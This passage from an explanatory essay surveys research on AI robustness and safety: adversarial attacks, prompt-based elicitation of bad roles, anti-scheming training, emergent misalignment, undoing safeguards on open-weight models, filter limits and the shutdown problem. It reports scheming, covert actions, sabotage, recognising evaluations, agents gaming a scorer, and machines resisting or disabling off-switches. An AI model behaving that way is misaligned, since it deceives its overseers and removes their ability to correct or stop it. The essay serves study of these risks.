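Colbrook and colleagues also proved that if the measurements can distinguish any two images of the expected kind, an algorithm can construct networks that are both stable and accurate. The avoidable part of the error shrinks exponentially as layers are added. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the 2021 preprint of the work, shows that the condition holds with high probability for sampling schemes like those in medical scanners. It also illustrates how stability without such a condition can come with poor accuracy. A network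 trained on pictures of ellipses was quite stable, but it almost erased a detail that was not in its training data. In *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI*, a summary for general readers, the three mathematicians stress that "not all AI is inherently flawed".

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple classification tasks, any training method that uses ReLU networks of a fixed design produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. The fixed design matters because the accurate and stable networks may have a different one.

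### Borders between classes

In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways computation can fail. In Type 1 failure, no algorithm solves the problem correctly for every input. In Type 2 failure, a correct solver exists, but no algorithm can learn it from data.

Type 1 failure affects any classifier whose classes touch. Suppose all numbers below 1 belong to class A and all others to class B. A computer that receives the input as an endless decimal may read 0.9999 and then more 9s forever, without being able to determine whether a smaller digit will follow. If class A instead runs from 0 to 1, class B from 2 to 3, and no other inputs occur, the computer only has to check whether the number is below 1.5. Boche and colleagues proved that such a gap is necessary to avoid this failure, and that no general procedure can detect the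 inputs on which an approximate solution goes wrong. A self-driving car therefore can't be guaranteed to request help in every case where this limit affects it.

Their Type 2 result is that no learning algorithm can recover every network's behaviour exactly from examples, when the design and the number of examples are fixed and the weights can be any real number. If a small error is acceptable, an algorithm exists that matches every training example to within that error, but it is theoretical and would be too slow to use.

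Rounding removes most of these problems. Digital computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a bounded range contains only finitely many inputs, and an algorithm could in principle look up the correct class for each one. Language models receive a limited number of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so their inputs don't involve endless decimals. But Boche and colleagues show that when the underlying problem is continuous, as with a car's surroundings, no algorithm can check in general whether the rounded version is faithful to it.

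These results concern perfect correctness, but a classifier that errs only on inputs very close to a boundary between classes may be good enough. *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) suggests that digital hardware may be unable to meet some legal demands for trustworthy AI, but it calls its own notion of trustworthiness "rather strict".

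### A proof that fails

In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) argues that every useful neural network must be full of "catastrophic" points, where a tiny change to the input causes a large change in behaviour, and that perfect control is therefore mathematically impossible. The proof has errors at each main step, so it does not establish either claim.

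The universal approximation theorem is about what a family of networks can represent, not how every network in it behaves. It states that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function. Yao concludes that a useful network must be unstable because some of these functions are very unstable. This does not follow, since polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on an interval, yet the polynomial $3x$ is stable. Yao adds that a randomly chosen large network would almost certainly be unstable, but training does not choose networks at random.

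He then cites the mathematician Hassler Whitney for the claim that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities, meaning that every small region contains some. Whitney's 1955 theorem implies nearly the opposite. It states that a typical smooth map from a plane to a plane has only two kinds of singularity: folds, which lie along curves, and cusps, which are isolated points. Together they have zero area. The function $x^2$ also shows that a singularity is not a sudden jump, since it has one at 0, where its slope is zero and its output changes least.

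For ReLU networks, Yao counts every place where a unit switches on or off as a catastrophe. The slope of the output changes there, but the output does not jump, as in the small network $f$ that the verifier's methods proved safe. Yao calculates that a network with 100 units and two inputs is "catastrophically unstable" on over 40% of its input space, because that share lies within 0.01 of a switching line. Dividing all the weights in the last layer by a million would leave the lines and Yao's figure unchanged, even though the output would then hardly vary with the input.

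One of his formulas is also impossible. It puts the share of catastrophic points at no less than

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\alpha\,\frac{C}{\delta^{d-1}}\right),$$

where $C$ is the size of the network, $d$ the number of inputs, $\delta$ the size of the perturbation and $\alpha$ a positive constant. With two or more inputs, this share approaches 100% as the perturbation gets smaller. But if a change of up to 0.001 can make a network fail, so can a change of up to 0.01, so the share can only shrink or stay the same. From this formula Yao derives a maximum safe size of about 0.00003, which even a network with one unit would exceed more than 30,000 times.

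Yao's remaining argument is that adversarial inputs prove real-world tasks themselves to be unstable, so a network has to learn the instability. However, an adversarial photograph still shows the same object, so the correct label stays the same and only the network's answer changes. The instability therefore belongs to the network and not the task. Yao also points out that a trained network's outputs are very sensitive to changes in some of its weights. That is a different kind of sensitivity, since an attacker who controls only the input can't change the weights.

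Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a failure, because real data occupy a small part of the input space. This describes current networks reasonably well, but it fits poorly with his claim that almost every point is a potential failure. His conclusion that useful networks always have some dangerous inputs could still be true, but he doesn't prove it.

### Superhuman Go programs

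The board game Go is a useful test of whether a highly capable system is also robust, because the rules settle who has won. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to exploit KataGo, and these opponents won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. They were not good at Go in general and won because KataGo made serious blunders against them. Human experts could learn the same approach and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

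Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tried three defences and trained new opponents against each. The new opponents won 91% of games against a KataGo trained on positions constructed to resemble the known weakness, 81% against one trained in repeated rounds against an attacker that was also training, and 78% against a program built on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network. Some of the defences worked well against the earlier attacks, but most of the new attacks exploited variations of the same weakness. The programs had evidently learned to counter particular examples of the weakness but not the weakness in general.

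Nothing in mathematics makes such failures necessary. Go is a finite game, so a perfect strategy exists, and a program that followed it could never lose from a winning position. A table listing the best move for every position would give such a program, but Go has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions, too many to store. Nobody knows how to get the same reliability from a network small enough to train.

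## Can training or filtering put a behaviour out of reach?

Retraining protected KataGo against known attacks, but new attacks still beat it. Developers of language models similarly train a model to avoid a behaviour, and they often add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Both methods can make a behaviour rarer, but a constraint must remove it from the reachable set, so that no permitted input can produce it.

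### A bad component that keeps some weight

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, making a behaviour rare does not protect a model against prompts chosen to bring it back. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before the model has read anything. It is as if an actor decided before each performance, with a small probability $\alpha$, to play a villain, and then stayed in the role. The audience doesn't know which role the actor chose, but every line is evidence. A language model continues whatever text it has, so text that is more typical of the villain shifts its continuation towards the villain.

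Suppose each sentence of the prompt favours the bad component by $\beta$ nats, the unit of natural logarithms. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after $n$ sentences are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, each sentence is about 1.65 times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, the odds are about even after 28 sentences, since $\ln(10^6)$ is 13.8 and $13.8/0.5$ is 27.6. After 40 sentences, the odds are about 485 to 1 in favour of the bad component. More training might reduce $\alpha$ a thousandfold, to one in a billion, but an attacker would need only 14 more sentences to reach the same odds.

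The theorem itself is about average behaviour. Each sentence has a score from $-1$ for very bad to $+1$ for very good, and the bad component's expected score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ in every context. Then there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the expected score of the whole model below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. In the example, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, this is about 35 sentences.

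Wolf and colleagues proved similar results for several common defences. Having the model write 1,000 answers and keeping the best one adds only 14 sentences to the prompt needed to produce the behaviour in the example. A fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens that prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to write more to outweigh them.

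Wolf and colleagues point out that keeping prompts short offers some protection. But at 0.5 nats per sentence, a model that can read 10,000 sentences would need an $\alpha$ far below $e^{-5000}$ to be safe, and no amount of testing could confirm a value that small.

### Does a real model behave like a mixture?

Anyone can write a model's output as a mixture of two components, for example by sorting the sources of its training text into two groups. The theorem makes the much stronger assumptions that the bad component stays bad in every context and that additional sentences keep favouring it over the good one.

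The theorem covers only behaviours that belong to a persistent role, not every behaviour that has some probability of occurring. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a harmful sentence at every step, whatever text came before, then no prompt can make harmful behaviour more likely. This model has no lasting bad component, because the chance of an unbroken run of harmful sentences is one in a trillion for two sentences and shrinks with each further one. The theorem also does not apply to a model that becomes more careful as the text grows more suspicious.

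Whether trained models have such roles is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 assistant, increasingly long contexts chosen according to the theory. Its behaviour turned bad after about three sentences, close to the length implied by their estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An opening instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

This is good but limited evidence that some models have something like a persistent bad role. Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so the researchers used separately trained copies as stand-ins. They also tested only two behaviours, in a single family of older models.

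In the same experiments, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the trained assistant than in the text predictor it came from. They conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, and therefore easier to elicit with a prompt. For example, if training reduced $\alpha$ from one in a hundred to one in a million but raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the prompt needed for even odds would shrink from 46 sentences to 28.

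### Training a model not to scheme

Training can still greatly reduce bad behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied scheming, where a model appears to follow its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task.

Deliberative alignment teaches a model to read a written specification and reason about it before acting. The specification forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and requires the model to refuse and alert people if it can't comply. The developers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, on a narrow set of situations, then tested both on 26 evaluations that other researchers had built independently. Together, the evaluations covered more than 180 situations.

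OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The test situations were designed to tempt the models, so the rates in ordinary use may be quite different. On conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently and warns against comparing the figures directly, but it does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

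One possible reason is that the models sometimes recognised the tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated more often after the training, rising from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers also edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and less common when they added them.

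The tests that o3 mentions in its reasoning can't explain the whole improvement. Even if every sample with such a mention would otherwise have contained a covert action, this would account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The problem is likely to grow, because ordinary capability training increased mentions of being evaluated even more, from 2.0% to 20.6% during one OpenAI run that included no training against scheming.

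Apollo Research also found some serious failures that remained after training. In rare cases, the models acted covertly without considering the specification, or considered it and acted covertly anyway. In a few very rare cases, they made up new principles or badly misrepresented the specification.

Apollo Research and OpenAI also tried to suppress an existing goal. They first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its supposed successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, but further probing still found cases where the model acted on it. The researchers did not test a model that resisted the training itself.

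The effect weakened slightly after further training on skills such as coding. o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The model also became slightly more likely to treat the rules as optional. Apollo Research concludes that the method, as studied, will not be enough for future models.

### Letting AI agents do the training

Developers have to repeat this work for every kind of failure, which takes a lot of researchers' time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do it instead. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, ten known failures to mitigate. These included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and following instructions hidden in the material being processed, as the mail assistant did.

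Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program then scored the method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A rise from 0.40 to 0.85, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

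Several rules made it harder to get a high score without a real improvement. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' data, and a method was disqualified if it clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents found a separate method for reducing each of the ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human safety researchers had also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human one each time. The comparison was unequal, because the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

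Most of the models that the agents trained had only two to seven billion weights. In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 of these examples closed 65% of the gap in simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, closed 72%, so more than a quarter of the gap remained on this measure.

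Chen and colleagues show that training can reduce these failures, but they do not claim that it eliminates them. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. Their approach also needs a benchmark for each failure, and some failures are too rare or too new to have one.

A monitoring program found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

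Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, so that developers wrongly believe a model is safe. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure. The risk remains for questions that have no agreed test, such as whether a model has hidden aims.

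### When training changes more than its target

Training on one task can also change behaviour on others. In a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o, a general assistant, to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, a website of the journal's publisher, the original model rarely wrote such code, while the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice.

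The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect also appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba, and Nature Asia notes that it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks. One possible explanation is a persistent bad role of the kind Wolf and colleagues assume, since training that strengthened the role for code would also strengthen it for other tasks. But the retrained GPT-4o still answered most of the selected questions acceptably, so the role, if it exists, did not determine all of the model's answers.

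Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the effect was broad but uneven. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards. The training also shifted this activity in partly the same directions for the narrow task and the unrelated questions. Developers may therefore be able to predict some of the spread before training a model.

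The anti-scheming experiments showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor, it also took more covert actions unrelated to sabotage. This spread can help developers, since training against a few kinds of covert action reduced many others, but it also makes it difficult to change one behaviour without affecting others. A developer who checks only the behaviour the training targeted could miss a new problem.

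### When other people hold the weights

The attackers considered so far could only write prompts, but an attacker with an open-weight model can also undo the developer's training. Developers have tried to prevent this by making models resistant to harmful training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies how much such resistance can achieve.

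They assume that the attacker can change the weights freely but can't afford to train a comparable model from scratch. The defender may change the model only once, before release, and wants to maximise the number of training steps the attacker needs. The model's normal performance must stay the same.

The number of steps depends on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights change. If the error curves sharply in any direction, training has to use small steps to avoid overshooting. In the earlier one-weight network, the curvature is 8, and a step size of 0.05 reduces the distance to the right weight by 40% each time. If the network had another weight with such a high curvature that training could only use a step size of 0.00002, the first weight would move 0.016% of the remaining distance per step. Getting halfway would take about 4,300 steps instead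 of two.

Rosati and colleagues proved that a defender can create high curvature through the weights of a single layer. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the network's largest curvature. The bound rises in proportion to the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any input. The bound also depends on how the matrix aligns with the rest of the network, and can be weak if the alignment is poor.

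Their method, SpecDef, uses this result by greatly increasing the largest singular values of some layers and adding a new layer after each that reverses the effect. The network's outputs stay the same, but the curvature becomes so high that ordinary training makes almost no progress. The procedure takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights.

The SpecDef defence slows down standard training methods, both in theory and in experiments, when nobody is trying to get around it. Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who knows enough can overcome a broad class of such defences, including their own, and restore fast training. The resources this takes grow only in proportion to the size of the model. The defence could still prevent accidental damage, for example when a company weakens an open-weight model's safeguards by training it on company documents.

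Earlier defences do badly even without an attack designed to defeat them. Rosati and colleagues tested nine methods meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model with eight billion weights. Before retraining, the models correctly answered 20% to 34% of the questions on a multiple-choice test. At one ordinary training setting, all nine recovered to over 60% within about 90 steps on average. Evidently, training could quickly restore knowledge that had become hard to reach through prompts.

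The theorem covers only defences that work by slowing training down, so it doesn't prove that open-weight models can never resist harmful training. Rosati and colleagues recommend looking for other kinds of defence. For instance, a model that never learned the dangerous material would give an attacker nothing to restore, although the attacker could still supply the material.

### Can a filter catch what training leaves?

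Developers who keep the weights private can place filters around the model. A prompt filter blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, and an output filter blocks harmful answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that neither kind can work in every case.

Their main theorem is about prompt filters and makes these assumptions:

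- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- When in use, the filter can't fully inspect the model's weights and design.
- It must let through nearly all the prompts from an innocent source that produces many different ones.
- Time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that are quick to create but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time.

Under these assumptions, there is a model with harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones. Any model also has a counterpart of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient output filter can distinguish them from the original model's. This holds even for filters that use more computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, because they lack the intelligence and access needed to judge its behaviour.

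That conclusion is broader than the theorems, which prove that some models defeat every filter of the stated kind. The paper acknowledges that the model in its main proof is contrived. The standard of harm in the output theorem was also chosen to suit the proof. The theorems do not establish whether any assistant in actual use has prompts or outputs of this kind.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude filters that can read the model's internal activity and filters as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that a filter that powerful would itself need to be safe, and that developers could then use it instead of the untrusted model. This objection is reasonable, but a filter that only answers yes or no may be easier to constrain than an assistant that can write anything, because it has far fewer possible outputs.

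### Advice for a defender that an attacker can also read

Even a perfect filter would have to decide which requests to allow, and sometimes a harmful request and a harmless one are identical. To protect herself, the mail assistant's owner might ask how thieves trick assistants into revealing bank statements, and a thief could ask the same question.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a game between a defender, an attacker and an AI. Any gain for the defender is an equal loss for the attacker, and vice versa. The AI's objective is to help the defender without helping the attacker, but it can't identify who is asking, so any advice it gives is available to both.

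In one example, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a defender and an attacker simultaneously choose where to look. If only one chooses correctly, that player gets the whole treasure, worth 1. Otherwise each gets half. Without advice, each player averages ½. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always chooses correctly. Half the time the attacker guesses wrong and she gets 1. Otherwise they share, so she averages ¾. But if the AI tells both players, they always share, and the defender averages ½ again.

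The main theorem covers a large class of such games. It assumes that the attacker can compute whatever the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. It proves that an AI can't meet all three of these conditions:

- It always gives the defender enough information to find her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker does not have enough information to find his.
- It gives everyone the same advice.

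The reason is that finding a best strategy from scratch can be hard in a large game, but the defender's best strategy gives the attacker a shortcut. In nearly all such games, he can work out his own by solving a set of linear equations. (If the attacker could find his best strategy without help, the AI's advice would make no difference. The theorem therefore matters only if an unproven but widely believed conjecture about computing is true.)

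The theorem rules out perfect help, but partial help can still favour the defender. Mattsson and colleagues give a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two only the attacker's does. If the AI always announces the situation, each player wins half the time, because each wins when their own choice matters. If the AI instead announces only the two situations where the defender's choice matters, and gives the same uninformative message in the other two, the defender always wins in the first two and wins half the time in the others. She then wins ¾ of the time overall. A general warning to install security updates might work like this, because it is more useful to people who have something to protect.

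The AI's silence can also reveal information when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI will publicly confirm her strength whenever this helps her. The attacker can then infer from silence that she is weak. In the paper's example, this lowers the defender's average result from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it. The AI could avoid the loss by committing in advance never to reveal anything.

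Another solution is to stop giving everyone the same advice. A company can give its most capable model only to users it has checked, or the AI can ask questions that a genuine defender would find easier to answer than an attacker would. Attackers can imitate defenders, so this works only as well as the company or the AI can verify what users claim. The same difficulty arises whenever harm depends on context that the model doesn't have.

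### How well filters work in practice

Developers have to measure how many attacks a real filter will miss, because the theorems don't predict it. In February 2025, Anthropic published figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. On 10,000 artificial attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 86% for the model alone to 4.4% with the filters, so the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past the model's own training. They increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added about 24% to the compute needed. In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that uses less compute and has a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

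These results are much better than one might expect from the impossibility theorems, but they are averages. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some attackers would fail every time while others would learn from their failures. A company can also ban accounts that keep trying.

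In February 2025, Anthropic also invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight levels. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight. One of the four used a single method that worked on every level, which others could have reused until Anthropic changed the filters.

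## Can a system be designed to accept being switched off?

Training and filters let some failures through, so the people running an AI system also need to be able to stop it. An agent that can write code and send messages may have many ways to prevent this, and its designers want to ensure that it has no reason to use them.

### Why a system with a goal might resist

Suppose the mail assistant's only goal is to answer every message in the owner's inbox by Friday, and it can predict the effects of its actions. If the owner switches it off on Wednesday, some messages will go unanswered. Staying on improves its chances of success, so a program that always picks the best action for its goal will try to stay on, even if it has no survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Stuart Russell's version of this argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if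 you're dead".

The same reasoning works for almost any goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) extends it to attempts to correct the goal itself. If an agent has goal $U$ and learns that its programmers meant to give it goal $U^*$, it will still judge changing its goal to $U^*$ by how well the change serves $U$. By that standard the change makes things worse, so the agent may fully understand the programmers' mistake and still have an incentive to prevent them from fixing it.

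In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have several goals. If one is to respect what people want, staying on against their wishes could advance another goal but serve the agent's goals worse overall. He is right that the argument shows only that the agent has an incentive to resist, not that it will resist. But to guarantee control by design, designers would have to know that the other goals outweigh this incentive, and they can't determine a trained network's goals from its weights.

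### Five requirements and a button

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it does the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems or rewrites itself.

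They studied a small version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The programmers have written a normal goal $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and a goal $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent

1. shuts down if someone presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent this,
3. has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it,
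4. builds other agents only if they obey the button too, and
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design, which rewards the agent according to $U_N$ unless someone presses the button and according to $U_S$ if someone does, usually gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects 50 points from its normal work. If shutting down earns 10, the agent loses 40 points when someone presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent that. If shutting down earns 90, it gains 40 points and has a reason to provoke a press, perhaps by doing something harmful. Only a shutdown reward of exactly 50 avoids both problems, and the right number changes whenever the agent expects more or less from its normal work.

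*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes accepting the second problem and making shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that escaped human control would then switch itself off, which would also alert its developers to a dangerous ability. Such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper treats this risk as not very serious.

Utility indifference, a technique by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action $a$, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a compensating payment of

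$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

Here $E$ is the expected value. When the agent expects 50 points from normal work and 10 from shutdown, the payment is 40. If it comes to expect 200 points from normal work, the payment rises to 190. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal just to make a press more or less likely.

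But the agent also won't make any sacrifice to keep its shutdown behaviour intact, so the design fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software to control construction machinery, and it would take an extra minute to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button. If the agent skips this step and the machines keep running after the button is pressed, it does badly on $U_S$, but the compensating utility makes up for the loss. The agent therefore gains nothing from the extra minute and leaves the feature out.

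The second fault is that the agent has a reason to get the button pressed when its luck is bad. Before any press, it chooses its actions by averaging only over the cases in which the button is never pressed. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the coin lands heads in every case without a press, so it expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin, and this breaks the third requirement.

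Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating expectations might fix the second fault, but they considered the first harder to fix. They also pointed out that nobody had defined what shutting down means for a complicated agent. Stopping its machinery the moment someone presses the button may endanger people nearby, but letting it dismantle a half-finished building first could keep it running for days.

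They rejected the simpler idea of adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that still gains from deceiving people would look for methods that the penalties don't cover. They wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive people or block the button.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to resist being switched off by making the machine uncertain about what people want. In their game, a machine can act at once and bypass human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to benefit the human, but only she knows how much the action is worth to her.

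Suppose the machine estimates that the action is worth $+10$ to the human with probability 0.6 and $-10$ with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields $6 - 4 = 2$ on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If the machine waits and the human always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which yields $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average. The machine does best by waiting because the human's decision gives it information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

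People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $p$, waiting yields

$$0.6(1-p)\cdot 10 - 0.4p\cdot 10 = 6 - 10p.$$

This is better than acting at once only if $p$ is below 0.4. Above that, the machine acts without permission. Sometimes we want it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

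The limit on $p$ also depends on how confident the machine is. If it assigns a probability $q$ of at least one half to the action being good, acting yields $20q - 10$ and waiting yields $10q - 10p$. The machine therefore waits only if $p < 1 - q$, which means that the human must be less likely to err than the machine estimates it would be if it acted. At $q = 0.6$ the human must be wrong less than 40% of the time, but at $q = 0.99$ less than 1%, so a very confident machine would override almost anybody.

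Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model the human more realistically, as someone who errs mainly when little is at stake, and find a similar trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was less useful when it was more uncertain than the evidence justified, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

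### A machine that is wrong about people

The machine decides whether to wait based on its own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose an action is worth $-10$ to the owner, but the machine assigns a 99% probability to its being worth $+10$ and estimates that people decide wrongly 5% of the time. It calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for waiting, so it disables the switch. The owner then can't stop it, even though she knows the action is harmful.

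*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises an objection to the wider theory behind the game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine tries to serve a human's goals while inferring what they are. The paper argues that the button is a last resort for when the system is malfunctioning, so it should work even if the designers made a critical error in the system's initial beliefs or its reward. The paper suggests a small verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the system. The system should have no incentive to remove or ignore this module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the designers got much else wrong.

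Soares and colleagues had earlier given an example in which uncertainty doesn't help, because the agent is unsure how to reach its goal but the goal itself is wrong. The agent has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and doesn't know what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, stresses this assumption but presents work on corrigibility as the strongest reply to its own argument. It also discusses AI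 researcher Paul Christiano's proposal that training could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance. This would work only if the habit carried over to situations unlike those in training.

### Learning to avoid the button

A system that learns by trial and error may come to avoid its off switch without any reasoning about shutdown. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the operator shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out, which is less than sorting earns. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though the operator wanted the boxes brought in.

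Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it learns in the long run. It eventually behaves as would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Their method makes each interruption temporarily override the agent's choice of actions, so that the agent doesn't treat the interruption as part of the task.

Some common learning methods are already safely interruptible. In Q-learning, the agent estimates the value of each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the value of the best action available next, even if it doesn't take that action. Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but an interruption forces the agent to take one worth 0. Q-learning still uses 10. If the operator interrupts half the time,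 Sarsa uses 5 on average, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid places where interruptions happen. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

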